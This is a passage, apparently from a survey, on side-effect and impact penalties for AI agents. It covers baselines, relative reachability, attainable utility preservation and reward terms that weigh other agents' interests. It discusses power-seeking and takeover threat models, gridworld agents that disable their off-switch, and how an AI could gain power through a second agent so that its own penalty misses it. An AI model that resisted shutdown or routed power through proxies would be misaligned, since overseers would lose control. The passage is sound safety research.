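Each task i is to reach a particular state, and V(s, i) is the reachability of that state from s. F(i) is the probability that i will be the next task, and it is equal for all states. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't, as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula reduces to the earlier reward for reversibility.

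This version leads to interference. Krakovna and colleagues describe a world that moves permanently from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. The agent does so whenever F(0) is greater than (1 − γ) × F(1). With γ at 0.99, the agent allows the change only if tasks that need the new state are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need the old one.

The improved version adds an imaginary second agent, the *reference agent*. It starts from the state the world would be in if the AI had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. Both agents set off for the same goal. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are there:

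V(s, s′, i) = expected value of γ^max(N, N′)

N is the number of steps the AI needs to complete the task from its actual state s, and N′ is the number the reference agent needs from the baseline state s′. If the person would have eaten the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs the sushi. That task is worth 0 whatever the AI does, so the AI gains nothing by saving the sushi. It still loses reward for breaking a vase that would otherwise have survived.

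In a deterministic world, N and N′ are fixed numbers, and γ^max(N, N′) is the smaller of γ^N and γ^N′. The relative reachability penalty for the same goal is γ^N′ minus that smaller number. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs two steps:

| Steps the AI needs | γ^N | Future-task reward | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
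| Never arrives | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The reward and the penalty add up to 0.81 in every row. That total depends only on the baseline, which the AI can't affect, so raising the reward is the same as lowering the penalty. This holds only if the baseline runs from the start of the episode. If the baseline is instead one step of inaction, the AI's earlier actions also change N′.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in the sushi world, the box world, a world with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The exact version ran out of memory on the larger puzzle, so they also trained a small neural network to estimate the values. The table shows the average number of interferences per episode in the sushi world and the average number of side effects per episode in the others.

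| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

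The reversibility reward failed wherever the task required an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin, which then disappears. The baseline made a difference only in the sushi world, the one world that changes on its own. The network was much less reliable than the exact version, and in the larger puzzle the agent still caused about a third of the side effects it caused without any extra reward.

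### What the proof about interference covers

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also define when an AI has an incentive to interfere. It has one if, with the task reward set to 0, it can earn more than it would by following the baseline policy. They prove that the future-task reward with a baseline creates no such incentive in a deterministic world. Since max(N, N′) is never less than N′, no behaviour can earn more than γ^N′ on any task at any step, and following the baseline policy earns exactly that.

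The proof does not extend to worlds that involve chance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and knocks over a vase, and the reference agent's world is simulated with its own independent random events. If the AI does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time. If the AI guards the vase, this rises to 90%, so it has a reason to get in the person's way. Using the same random outcomes in both worlds removes this incentive, because the vase then survives in both 90% of the time whether or not the AI guards it. Krakovna and colleagues propose this for simulations, where a programmer can fix the random numbers, but it is unclear how anyone could do it elsewhere.

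The definition also covers only an AI that has no task. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out to Krakovna that the definition does not rank the other policies, and an AI with a task will follow one of those. Krakovna agreed that the definition was not the final answer.

Finally, the proof takes the baseline policy as given, and with a poor baseline, the AI may not be penalized for damage it causes. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an AI is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If the baseline is one step of inaction, the AI is not penalized for spilling the coffee in the car, because a crash would have spilled it anyway.

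### The open door

With the one-step baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed every test in 2019, but none of those tests included a case where the agent should undo something it had done. In the 2020 paper's example of such a case, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Suppose the penalty for losing the vase is 0.5. With the one-step baseline and rollouts, the agent receives this penalty when it opens the door, because the forecast now includes a broken vase. The broken vase is then the default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it doesn't cancel the first one. If the penalty also counts gains, as in AUP, closing the door adds another 0.5 because it changes the forecast again. If the baseline is inaction throughout, the penalty compares the outcome with a house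 whose door never opened, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

The same fault could kill someone in an example from *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, by Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020). A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and will then by default run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The AI receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian as soon as it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the AI has no incentive to brake.

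Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but saving the vase was the point of the task, while opening the door was only a means to an end. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the one-step baseline in 2019. In 2020 they instead recommended inaction throughout, with the task reward rewritten so that the agent has no reason to put the vase back. The agent would earn reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt.

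Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the side effects of keeping that work in place. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off. Filan raised the related problem that if an AI finds a cure for cancer, every patient who lives longer makes the world differ from one in which the AI did nothing, and no designer can list all the good consequences in a reward function.

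Krakovna has suggested restarting the baseline each time the agent earns its task reward. This would also limit how far the baseline, a world in which the AI never acted, diverges from the real world as the AI runs longer. On AXRP, Krakovna still called the choice of baseline an open question that might have no good answer, but expected any successful measure to include some count of available options.

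### Who does the reaching

These options matter because people may want to use them. In Krakovna's example, someone wants flowers in the vase for a dinner party, but the formulas measure whether the AI, rather than that person, could put them there. In R(x; y), the maximum is over the AI's policies and N counts the AI's steps. In the future-task reward, the reference agent is a copy of the AI in a different starting position. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues criticise the earlier work for this focus on the AI. In 2026, Overman and Bayati still described relative reachability as penalising an agent for reducing its own ability to reach states.

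This is consistent with the 2020 paper's motivation, as long as the AI will carry out all the later tasks itself. It becomes a problem when people want to do some tasks themselves and their abilities differ from the AI's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shared kitchen in which a tall agent puts away the salt before a shorter one cooks. When the tall agent considered only its own future tasks, it could leave the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter agent needed an extra step. When it considered the shorter agent's abilities, it put the salt within reach without extra effort.

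Distance can also make the two counts differ. In a comment under Vika's post, Turner noted that a vase on the other side of the planet would never show up in AUP's calculations. If γ is 0.99 and the vase is 1,000 steps from the AI, the AI's reachability for a state that involves handling it is about 0.00004, compared with 0.99 for an owner one step away. The gap also grows with the AI's abilities. Naiff and Goel observe that a powerful enough agent can do drastic things and still be able to reach its goals. An AI that can quickly rebuild a house loses little by demolishing it, but the people who lived there may be unable to rebuild it.

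To measure a person's options instead, we can replace the AI's best policy with the person's:

R_person(x; y) = expected value of γ^N when the person follows their own policy for reaching y

N now counts the person's steps, and the rest of the relative reachability formula stays the same. In the corridor example with γ = 1, shutting a gate that the robot can reopen has a penalty of 0 if we measure the robot's reachability, but 1/3 if we measure the person's and the gate stays shut.

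The designer must then decide whether "the person's policy" means the best the person could do or what the person is likely to do. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) defines a score for each. The first counts goals that are no longer possible, and the second counts plans that no longer work. In the paper's example, a robot truck leaves oil on every cell it crosses, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to reach a fountain. If the truck drives straight to its factory, it blocks all three goals, so the first score is 3. If it cleans up some of the oil on the way, only the wood is out of reach, and the first score is 1. The second score is then 2, because the raccoon's usual path to the fountain is still oily and it has to find another way.

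Either choice requires the designer to know which actions the person can take, which goals the person might have and how much each goal matters. The published reachability measures do not need this knowledge. As with the gate, the score also depends on predictions of how the person and the AI will behave later. In the 2019 experiments, the agent learned its own reachability by recording which states each of its moves connected. An agent never makes the person's moves, so it would have to learn about them by watching people or from a supplied model. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic estimates of what other agents value, and warn that an AI with the wrong estimates may still harm those agents.

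The designer would still need a suitable baseline. A person who eats the sushi can no longer eat it later, so an AI that protects the person's options relative to a starting-state baseline would have a reason to take the dish away.

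## Whether limiting the AI's own power protects other people

To protect people's options directly, an AI has to know what people can do and what they might want. AUP doesn't require this knowledge, because it measures only what the AI itself could achieve. Turner has also defended this approach on the grounds that an AI that never gains much power for itself has no reason to take power from anyone else.

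Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the idea with Turner, spelled out what it has to explain. An event matters to people when it changes their ability to get what they want. The penalty restrains the AI's ability to get what the AI wants, and those goals differ from people's, or nobody would need an impact measure. Something has to link the two abilities. Turner's link rests on three premises:

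1. When an AI with a wrong goal does catastrophic harm, it does so because the harm gains it power.
2. The penalty detects gains in power.
3. Power that serves the AI's goal is held by the AI.

If all three are true, a large enough penalty removes the motive for catastrophe. None of them refers to what people value, which is the main advantage Turner claims. The AI does not need to recognise a person. An AI tasked with making paperclips can improve its production process a little, but it loses too much reward if it builds a chain of factories or copies itself.

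Other researchers doubt that a measure can ignore human values and still be useful. Krakovna shares this doubt and, on AXRP, credited it to Shah and mentioned an example from Stuart Armstrong in which judging an effect on a bucket of water requires knowing something about people's preferences. Shah thinks it is hard for one measure to be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do useful work, but grants that power is easier to define without reference to people than niceness is.

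Turner also acknowledges that, because the penalty ignores values, it restricts an AI with good goals as much as one with bad goals. Such an AI couldn't be used to protect the world from dangerous AIs, because that would take a great deal of power.

### Does catastrophic harm have to pay?

Turner calls the first premise the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*. According to this conjecture, wrong goals tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal because power helps an AI pursue those goals. A catastrophe here is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want.

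Two claims support the conjecture. One is that people who still control their future can recover from most losses, so their long-run prospects stay reasonably good. The other is that an AI normally has a reason to take that control only if doing so helps it pursue its own goal. Most goals require resources, and resources one agent uses are not available to another. Turner imagines two agents with the same reward function, which rewards each for its own power. They still fight, because each can gain by removing the other.

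The conjecture doesn't cover goals that value harm for its own sake, or damage that builds up from many AIs acting at once. Within those limits, Turner sees it as filling a gap in the argument from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Turner said on AXRP that this explains why an AI with an imperfect goal would do somewhat badly, but not why everyone would die.

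Gaining power doesn't always help an agent achieve its goal. In another of Turner's examples, an agent can teleport to every place on Earth except one. It could spend a step upgrading its teleporter to reach the last place, which would give it slightly more power, but for most destinations it does better to go there at once. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that a wide range of goals make power worth pursuing, but that the claim may be of little use for prediction, because many options can't be ranked by power until we know the agent's goals. It is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Turner is most worried about such agents, so Tarsney's result supports the conjecture more strongly in the cases that matter most.

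The conjecture also doesn't establish the conclusion that Turner draws from it. A reader of Turner's posts pointed out that people stranded on the Moon would tend to die from lack of oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would live if they had oxygen. Similarly, power-seeking could be the usual cause of catastrophe without being the only thing that has to be prevented. In reply to such worries, Turner has stated the conjecture in a stronger form: if the best policy for a goal is catastrophic, and the goal doesn't value harm in itself, then power-seeking is the reason. The conclusion follows from this version, but this version is easier to refute, since a single kind of catastrophe without a gain in power is enough.

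Krakovna proposed a case in which limiting an AI's own power would not protect other people. Suppose an AI's task is to design new viruses in a laboratory, and one of them escapes and causes a pandemic. The pandemic doesn't help the AI design viruses, so a penalty on gains in the AI's ability to do its task would not count it, though it would count reading a biology textbook. Krakovna also noted that several global disasters people already worry about, such as accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, do not require anyone to take over the world.

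Turner accepts that an AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways, for example by mismanaging a power grid and setting off a nuclear war. But the conjecture is about why a catastrophic policy would be the *best* one for the AI's goal, and an accident is not usually part of the best policy. This is a fair reply if the AI gains nothing by being careless, but care usually takes time or effort. If sealing a laboratory properly takes an hour that the AI could spend on its task, and a pandemic would not hinder that task, then the best policy for the task is to leave the laboratory badly sealed. Similarly, an agent crossing a room may walk through a vase because going around it would take longer, even though breaking the vase gains the agent no power.

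*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent whose designer gives it a proxy for the true reward. The proxy carries only a limited number of bits of information about what people want. The paper shows that unless this number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe. By people's standards, the agent would do better if it ignored the proxy and followed the best policy available without it. If its capabilities are limited enough, though, maximising the same proxy can lead to results better than today's. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

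This supports the idea of limiting what an AI can do, but it doesn't show that AUP imposes the right limit. With one step of inaction as the baseline, AUP penalises *changes* in the AI's abilities. If the AI can already cause a catastrophe on the first day, its existing abilities are part of the baseline and incur no penalty.

In 2020 Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, Turner gave an 85% chance that penalising power would prevent catastrophe, provided someone could implement the idea exactly as intended. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 60%. Turner gave only a 25% chance that any simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

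### Effects the AI's own values do not register

The penalty counts an effect only if the effect changes what the AI could achieve. Discounting makes distant states worth almost nothing to the AI, so effects as far away as Turner's vase on the other side of the planet barely change the penalty. A larger discount factor γ makes distant effects count for more, but it also makes delays count for less. With γ at 1, distance no longer reduces the penalty, but damage that the AI could eventually repair adds nothing to it, however long the repair would take.

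Turner originally presented measuring only the AI's own abilities as a strength. If an AI's action rearranged stars that nobody will ever reach, the physical change would be enormous but would matter little to most people, and the AI could ignore it. It could also ignore which storms around the world its movements might have set off. However, other people may be able to reach things that the AI cannot, and even changes to unreachable stars would matter to astronomers.

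Turner later wrote that AUP will probably have trouble with AIs that don't have bodies. A robot has to deal with the objects around it, so breaking one makes some of its own goals harder to reach. A program can affect people, near or far, with whom it has no further dealings, and its ability to reach its own goals may not change.

Turner replies to the objection about distant effects by separating two purposes of an impact measure: stopping a very capable AI from seizing power, and preventing undesirable side effects, such as broken vases or a car running over ten cats when it could have run over two pigeons. Turner agrees that the second purpose requires information about what people value, because it can't be inferred from the AI's abilities that cats matter more than pigeons. Turner thinks that the first purpose doesn't require such information and that it takes priority. While people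 still have power over an AI, a clever AI has a reason to avoid breaking their vases, because doing so would get it into trouble. Once people lose that power, a list of protected objects probably won't help them.

This answers the objection about vases, but a distant effect can also be a disaster. If an AI's action poisons a reservoir on another continent, its own values may hardly change. Turner would have to say that an AI is unlikely to have a reason to do this unless it gains power from it. That reply repeats the conjecture, so it holds only if the conjecture does.

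### Measuring gains with the AI's own task

Even close at hand, a gain in power may not register if the auxiliary goals are the wrong ones. An agent gains power so that it can do better at its own task, and its ability to pursue some randomly chosen goal need not rise at the same time. For very capable AIs, Turner therefore proposed in 2020 to drop the auxiliary reward functions and use the task reward itself:

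penalty(s, a) = max( V(after a) − V(after nothing), 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, nothing) )

V is now the attainable utility for the task. The top line leaves out the reward the AI earns at this step, so the AI can collect reward freely as long as it doesn't become better able to collect more later. The bottom line is what the AI loses by idling for one step, and including it stops the penalty from shrinking when the AI could easily make the same gain a moment later.

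Suppose γ is 0.99 and a factory robot can take over the neighbouring factory, which would give it a reward of 1 per step from then on. After the takeover, V is 100. If the robot idles for a step, it can still take over on the next one, so V is 99. The difference is only 1, and dividing it by the 0.99 the robot loses by idling gives a scaled penalty of about 1.01. Making a single paperclip by hand leaves V at 99, so its penalty is 0.

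In the gridworld with the off-switch, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while the original model-free version did so for every λ up to 1. Krakovna regarded this as far too little evidence. She suggested a world with three possible behaviours: putting a strawberry on a plate, putting a strawberry on a plate while taking over the world, and doing nothing. A good measure should produce the first. Krakovna suspected that this penalty would produce only the other two, depending on λ, because it and the task reward directly oppose each other. The penalty also doesn't address side effects at all, since it doesn't count losses and includes no goals other than the task.

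Shah questioned whether the idea made sense, since pursuing a goal over time means putting oneself in a position to achieve more of it later. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager whose boss wants plenty of paperclips this month but forbids any increase in production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and deal with problems. Shah asked whether the manager would be allowed to repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or find better steel. The boss could judge each case, but the formula would need a rule for deciding them. On AXRP a year later, Turner still thought there was a chance that some measure of this kind would make sense, but did not claim to have found it.

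### Servant or rival

Krakovna also objected to the focus on power because of SafeLife, the game in which AUP agents had to leave green cells alone. If someone cares only about green cells, an agent that destroys them harms that person even if it doesn't seek power. Turner replied that the conjecture was not meant to apply to SafeLife. The game has no other agents, so people can affect it only through the AI, and an AI that preserves its own options there also preserves theirs. Turner considered it an open question how to distinguish such cases from those in which the AI and people are rivals.

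Turner said on AXRP that in the first kind of case, people can lose only a limited amount if they can always correct the AI and it stays able to do what they really want. Suppose the AI could achieve 0.8 of what someone wants, and its actions reduce this by at most 0.1. If the person can redirect the AI at any time, they can still get at least 0.7.

Turner added that this assumes the AI's abilities are a good measure of the person's, which is not always true. A robot might be able to consume more coffee per minute than its owner. The bound also depends on the person being in charge. If someone seizes your land and fortifies it, they can still give it back to you, so their attainable utility for "you have your land" is high, while yours is close to zero. Daniel Filan suggested to Turner that AUP is therefore more useful the more willing the AI is to accept correction, and Turner agreed. AUP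 supplies only part of that willingness. In some settings it stops an AI from resisting its off-switch, but Turner said it does little to prevent manipulation, except where manipulation is a way of gaining power.

AUP's penalty on losses protects people if the AI serves them and they can use its abilities, while its penalty on gains protects them if the AI could become their rival. A second agent in the world affects the two penalties differently.

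### Power held jointly with a second agent

*Subagents and impact measures*, which summarises a series of posts that Armstrong wrote in 2020, deals with an AI whose actions have brought a second agent into the world. The baseline is inaction throughout, so in the baseline there is no second agent. For a goal g, let v(g; a, b) be the expected reward when the AI follows policy a and the second agent follows policy b. Let r(a) be what the second agent actually does when the AI follows a. Armstrong's analysis compares two quantities:

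AI's excess power(g) = [ highest v(g; a, r(a)) over all a ] − V(baseline, g)

joint excess power(g) = [ highest v(g; a, b) over all a and b ] − V(baseline, g)

An own-power measure uses the AI's excess power, which is what the AI could achieve beyond the baseline, given how the second agent would respond. The joint excess power is what the two agents could achieve beyond the baseline if both were devoted to the goal.

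The joint figure can never be the smaller of the two. Anyone choosing both policies freely could choose b = r(a), which gives the AI's own result, and might find something better. So for every goal:

AI's excess power ≤ joint excess power

A penalty on losses, max(−x, 0), gets smaller or stays the same as x rises. Putting the two quantities into it reverses the inequality:

joint loss ≤ AI's loss

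If the penalty keeps the AI's loss below some amount, it keeps the pair's loss below that amount too. A penalty on gains, max(x, 0), gets larger or stays the same as x rises, so the inequality keeps its direction:

joint gain ≥ AI's gain

Here the pair gains at least as much as the AI does, so keeping the AI's gain small doesn't limit what the pair could do. Both results still hold when the gains are summed over many goals with positive weights.

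Suppose a warehouse robot's goal is to move crates, and the value is the number moved per hour. If the robot had done nothing so far, it could move 10 crates an hour. While working, it brings in a crane operator.

| Present situation | Robot could move | Both together could move | Robot's excess power | Joint excess power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does what the robot asks | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
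| Operator ignores the robot | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Operator ignores the robot, has only a small crane, and the robot's arm is worn | 6 | 8 | −4 | −2 |

With the worn arm, a penalty on the robot's losses is 4 and one on the pair's losses would be 2, so the robot's penalty exceeds the pair's loss. When the operator ignores the robot, a penalty on the robot's gains is 0, although the pair could now move 40 more crates.

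The first two rows differ in whether the robot can direct the crane. The robot's attainable utility is a maximum over its own policies. If the operator follows requests, then "ask for the crates to be moved" is one of those policies, and the crane counts in full. The same goes for any person, company or program that acts on the AI's instructions. If the operator ignores requests, nothing the robot does will change how the operator uses the crane, and the formula treats the operator as a fixed part of the environment.

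The penalty on gains still has some effect in the second row. Whatever policy the robot follows, at most 10 crates get moved, because that is the most the robot could have arranged. In general, the penalty limits how well the AI and the second agent actually do on the auxiliary goals. But nobody cares about those goals for their own sake, and the operator may be using the crane for something else.

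So the premise that the AI holds the power serving its goal can be false. Power can serve a goal, or serve someone else's goal at other people's expense, without the AI controlling it. A capable AI might exploit this gap, but the gap comes from the formula, whatever the AI intends. One of Turner's readers asked about an AI that honestly invents a better solar cell and so makes its owner richer and more powerful than other people. Turner replied that even the ideal version of AUP does not directly penalise power that the user gains. In both the solar cell and crane examples, power passes to a third party, and a later comparison includes the score each measure gives a case of this kind.

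### What the result means for each measure

Relative reachability counts only losses, so Armstrong's inequality doesn't weaken its penalty. AUP also counts gains, and its penalty on gains fails to limit the combined power of the AI and a second agent. Armstrong pointed out that, strictly, this difference depends on how a measure treats gains and losses, not on whether it measures rewards or reachable states. Even so, he thought the result damages AUP far more, because AUP is meant to keep the AI weak and a second agent can make the pair strong. A second agent doesn't interfere with the goal of relative reachability, which is to keep the AI able to reach many states.

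Changing AUP's list of goals therefore doesn't solve the problem. Dropping the penalty on gains would restore the bound, but the gridworld agents penalised only for losses disabled their off-switch. A designer would have to give up one kind of protection to get the other.

The result for losses is also limited, because it compares the pair's abilities now with what the *AI alone* could have done in the baseline. That makes sense for a second agent that wouldn't otherwise exist, but people were there already. Suppose the operator and the crane had been in the warehouse all along, the operator had never taken requests from the robot, and the robot now breaks the crane. The robot could move 10 crates before and can move 10 now, so its penalty for this goal is 0. The joint excess power is also 10 − 10 = 0, and the inequality holds. But the robot and the operator could have moved 50 crates between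 them, and 40 of those are lost. A penalty on the AI's losses doesn't protect abilities the AI could never use, and the person behind the gate in the corridor is unprotected for the same reason.

Turner thought that measuring gains with the task reward would deal with Armstrong's result, because an AI wants power in order to do its task better and would gain nothing from an arrangement that held down its ability to do that task. Armstrong answered that the problem remained, because attainable utility still depends on which future actions are open to the AI itself. Turner largely accepted this, but earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be fixable, and Turner expected this one might be too. By the 2021 AXRP interview, Turner was inclined to think there was no clean way to stop an AI from taking power while it is still maximising a utility function.

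### The trouble with listing the other agents

Penalising the joint excess power directly would be an obvious remedy. Armstrong would like a measure that does this, but notes that it is very hard to specify what counts as a second agent. A crane operator is easy to identify, but it is less clear whether to count software that the AI has edited, a company that buys its designs, or a million people who follow its advice without knowing one another. The designer would also need to know what each agent could do, including agents that don't exist yet. The formula would treat any agent the designer left out as it treated the operator who ignored the robot.

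Turner has argued that a minimal design only needs to keep the AI from gaining much power itself. Another researcher disagreed, arguing that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more agents with different goals share a world, so a theory of power-seeking should include at least two agents. The same researcher pointed out that control over another agent's reward function is also a form of power, because it gives indirect power over whatever that agent controls.

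Even with a complete list of agents, a joint measure can miss a transfer of power between them. Suppose it covers the AI, the person who owns the crane and a firm next door, and the crane passes from the person to the firm. The three together can still move as many crates as before, so the joint excess power is 0, even though the person has lost the crane. To detect the transfer, a measure has to calculate separately what the person could achieve and what everyone else could.

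## Adding other agents' attainable rewards to the AI's objective

The most direct way to make that separate calculation is to work out attainable value for other agents rather than for the AI. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) does this and adds the result to the AI's reward. In its basic setting, the AI acts alone until its task ends. Other agents then use the same environment, each with a fixed policy that the AI can't control, like students who cook in a shared kitchen after a robot has finished there.

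### The formula and its variants

reward at every step = α₁ × task reward

extra reward at the last step = γ × α₂ × F(end state)

The two weights, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients, determine how much the AI's own reward (α₁) and other agents' future value (α₂) count. The AI ignores its own task if α₁ is 0 and ignores other agents if α₂ is 0.

F depends on what other agents can expect to achieve from the state the AI leaves behind. Since the designer is rarely sure what they will want, the formula uses a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). One value function might represent a person, one of several things that person might want, or a whole group. There are three versions of F:

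average = sum over V of P(V) × V(end)

worst case = lowest V(end) among all V with P(V) above 0

losses only = sum over V of P(V) × min( V(end), V(start) )

The average and worst-case versions reward the AI for helping people as well as for not harming them. The losses-only version gives no credit for raising a value above its starting level, so a benefit can offset a loss only within the same value function. For example, if the AI hides a pan, which adds three steps to a cook's work, and preheats the oven, which saves three, its score is the same as if it had done neither.

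The losses-only version uses a starting-state baseline, which led to interference in the sushi world. Here the AI can't interrupt other agents, because they don't act until it has finished, but it could still have a reason to stop natural changes that make someone worse off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) also penalises only negative changes, averaged over several value functions, but compares each action with doing nothing.

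The designer can also give each person a separate weight, or base the extra reward on whoever is worst off after averaging over each person's possible goals. The worst-case version, by contrast, can depend entirely on one unlikely goal.

Another version uses *options*, which in reinforcement learning are ready-made skills that can start only in certain states. F is then the probability that the skill someone tries next can start from the end state. If all skills are equally likely, F is the fraction of skills that are still usable.

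Because the extra reward comes only at the end, the AI may do best by never finishing. Suppose waiting carries no penalty and every possible end state has a value of −33 for the next person. The AI then waits forever, and the next person never gets a turn. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the average version if γ is 1, every step carries a penalty for the AI, and the AI can finish.

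### Tests in kitchens and workshops

When γ is 1, the simplest future-task reward is a special case of the average version in which all the value functions are the AI's own. The 2022 version of *Be Considerate* tests whether it matters whose value functions the AI uses. In the test, an AI cooks, and then another agent cooks in the same kitchen. Every action subtracts one point from the reward, and both weights are 1. Each cell in the table shows how many extra steps the AI took, followed by how many extra steps the next cook needed.

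| Extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, next cook fails | 0, next cook fails | 0, next cook fails | 0, 0 |
| From the AI's own future values | 1, 0 | 1, next cook fails | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| From the next cook's values | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the ingredients spoil unless the AI closes the fridge. The two cooks have the same abilities, so the AI behaves the same way whether it uses its own values or the next cook's. In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning would be enough for the AI, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. The AI disinfects it only when it uses the next cook's values. Salt is the case of the tall agent and the top shelf. In Cookies, the AI spends one step turning on the oven, which saves the next cook two steps.

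These are best cases because the AI was certain of the next cook's values. The version with the AI's own values also left out the baseline that Krakovna and colleagues recommend, although the AI would not have learned about the allergy from a baseline.

Another experiment shows how the versions of F differ. Six agents, each with a different entrance, want to play with the same doll, and the AI decides where to leave it. The AI leaves the doll near most of the other agents under the average version, and as close as possible to the furthest agent under the worst-case version. Under the losses-only version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent worse off. An AI that uses its own future values leaves the doll at its own entrance, and one without any extra reward takes the doll away.

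The weights matter as much as the choice of F. In a test of the options version, an AI needed a key to collect a package and then had to leave the key somewhere for five other agents. It could use the nearest room, which two of them could enter, a second room open to four, or a distant common area open to all five. The AI chose the nearest room when α₂ was 1, the second room when it was 5 and the common area when it was 25. When α₂ is 5, raising the share of agents who can get the key from 40% to 80% is worth two points, so the AI will take up to two extra steps to do it.

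Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also let two agents act at the same time in a workshop, where both need the only key to make a box. Here the AI's reward includes a weighted share of the other agent's reward at each step, instead of a value at the end.

| Weight on the other agent | What the AI does | AI's reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
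| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The AI loses 1 point by returning the key and the other agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile at any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. If the AI lets the other agent go first, it loses 8 points and the other agent gains 8, so this is worthwhile only at a weight above 1.

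The first threshold depends on how the designer scores failure. The other agent loses 100 points if it can't make its box. If it lost only 10, it would score −33 with or without the key, and no weight would give the AI a reason to return the key. Different people's rewards have no common scale, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to find weights that correct for this.

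A very high weight can also be wasteful. When the agents took turns in the workshop, an AI with a high enough α₂ carried extra materials to the factory for the next agent, and the average reward of the two fell. With α₁ at 1 and α₂ at 7, the AI will give up almost seven points of its own reward to save another agent one point.

A low weight on other agents' rewards can lead the AI to harm them when doing so increases its own reward enough. In another gridworld, the shortest route to the exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. With a weight of 1 on the owner's reward, the AI walks around the garden, but it would cross if the detour took more than 20 extra steps. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, because the next agent would otherwise cross the garden, and that harm now counts as 200 points. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child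 Proposal* (2026) avoids this kind of trade by first setting a limit on harm to the recipient. The AI then pursues its own objective using only actions that stay within the limit.

### What the designer has to know

The AI's choice can depend on what the designer assumes about who is affected, what they can do and what they might want.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a workshop with a robot that has to unload some crates. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it leaves the crates in front of the storeroom and 0.8 if it puts them away. Ana can climb over the crates, but Ben uses a wheelchair and can't get past them. Each person is equally likely to want to work at the bench or fetch something from the storeroom. A goal has a value of 1 if the person can achieve it and 0 otherwise. The robot uses the average version, with both weights and γ set to 1.

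| What the designer assumes | Total if crates block the storeroom | Total if robot puts crates away | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people, both goals, correct abilities | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | Puts crates away |
| Ben is not on the list | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | Blocks the storeroom |
| Both people only ever want the bench | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | Blocks the storeroom |
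| Ben can climb over crates | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | Blocks the storeroom |

Raising α₂ doesn't correct any of the three mistakes, because in each case the extra reward is the same whatever the robot does. An own-power measure could detect the blocked storeroom even if nobody listed Ben, but only if the crates got in the robot's way too.

Averaging can give Ben too little weight even when the list of people is complete. If ten people share the workshop and only Ben is blocked, his loss lowers the average by 0.05 instead of 0.25, and the robot moves the crates only if α₂ is above 4. Giving each person a separate weight and adding the results avoids this dilution.

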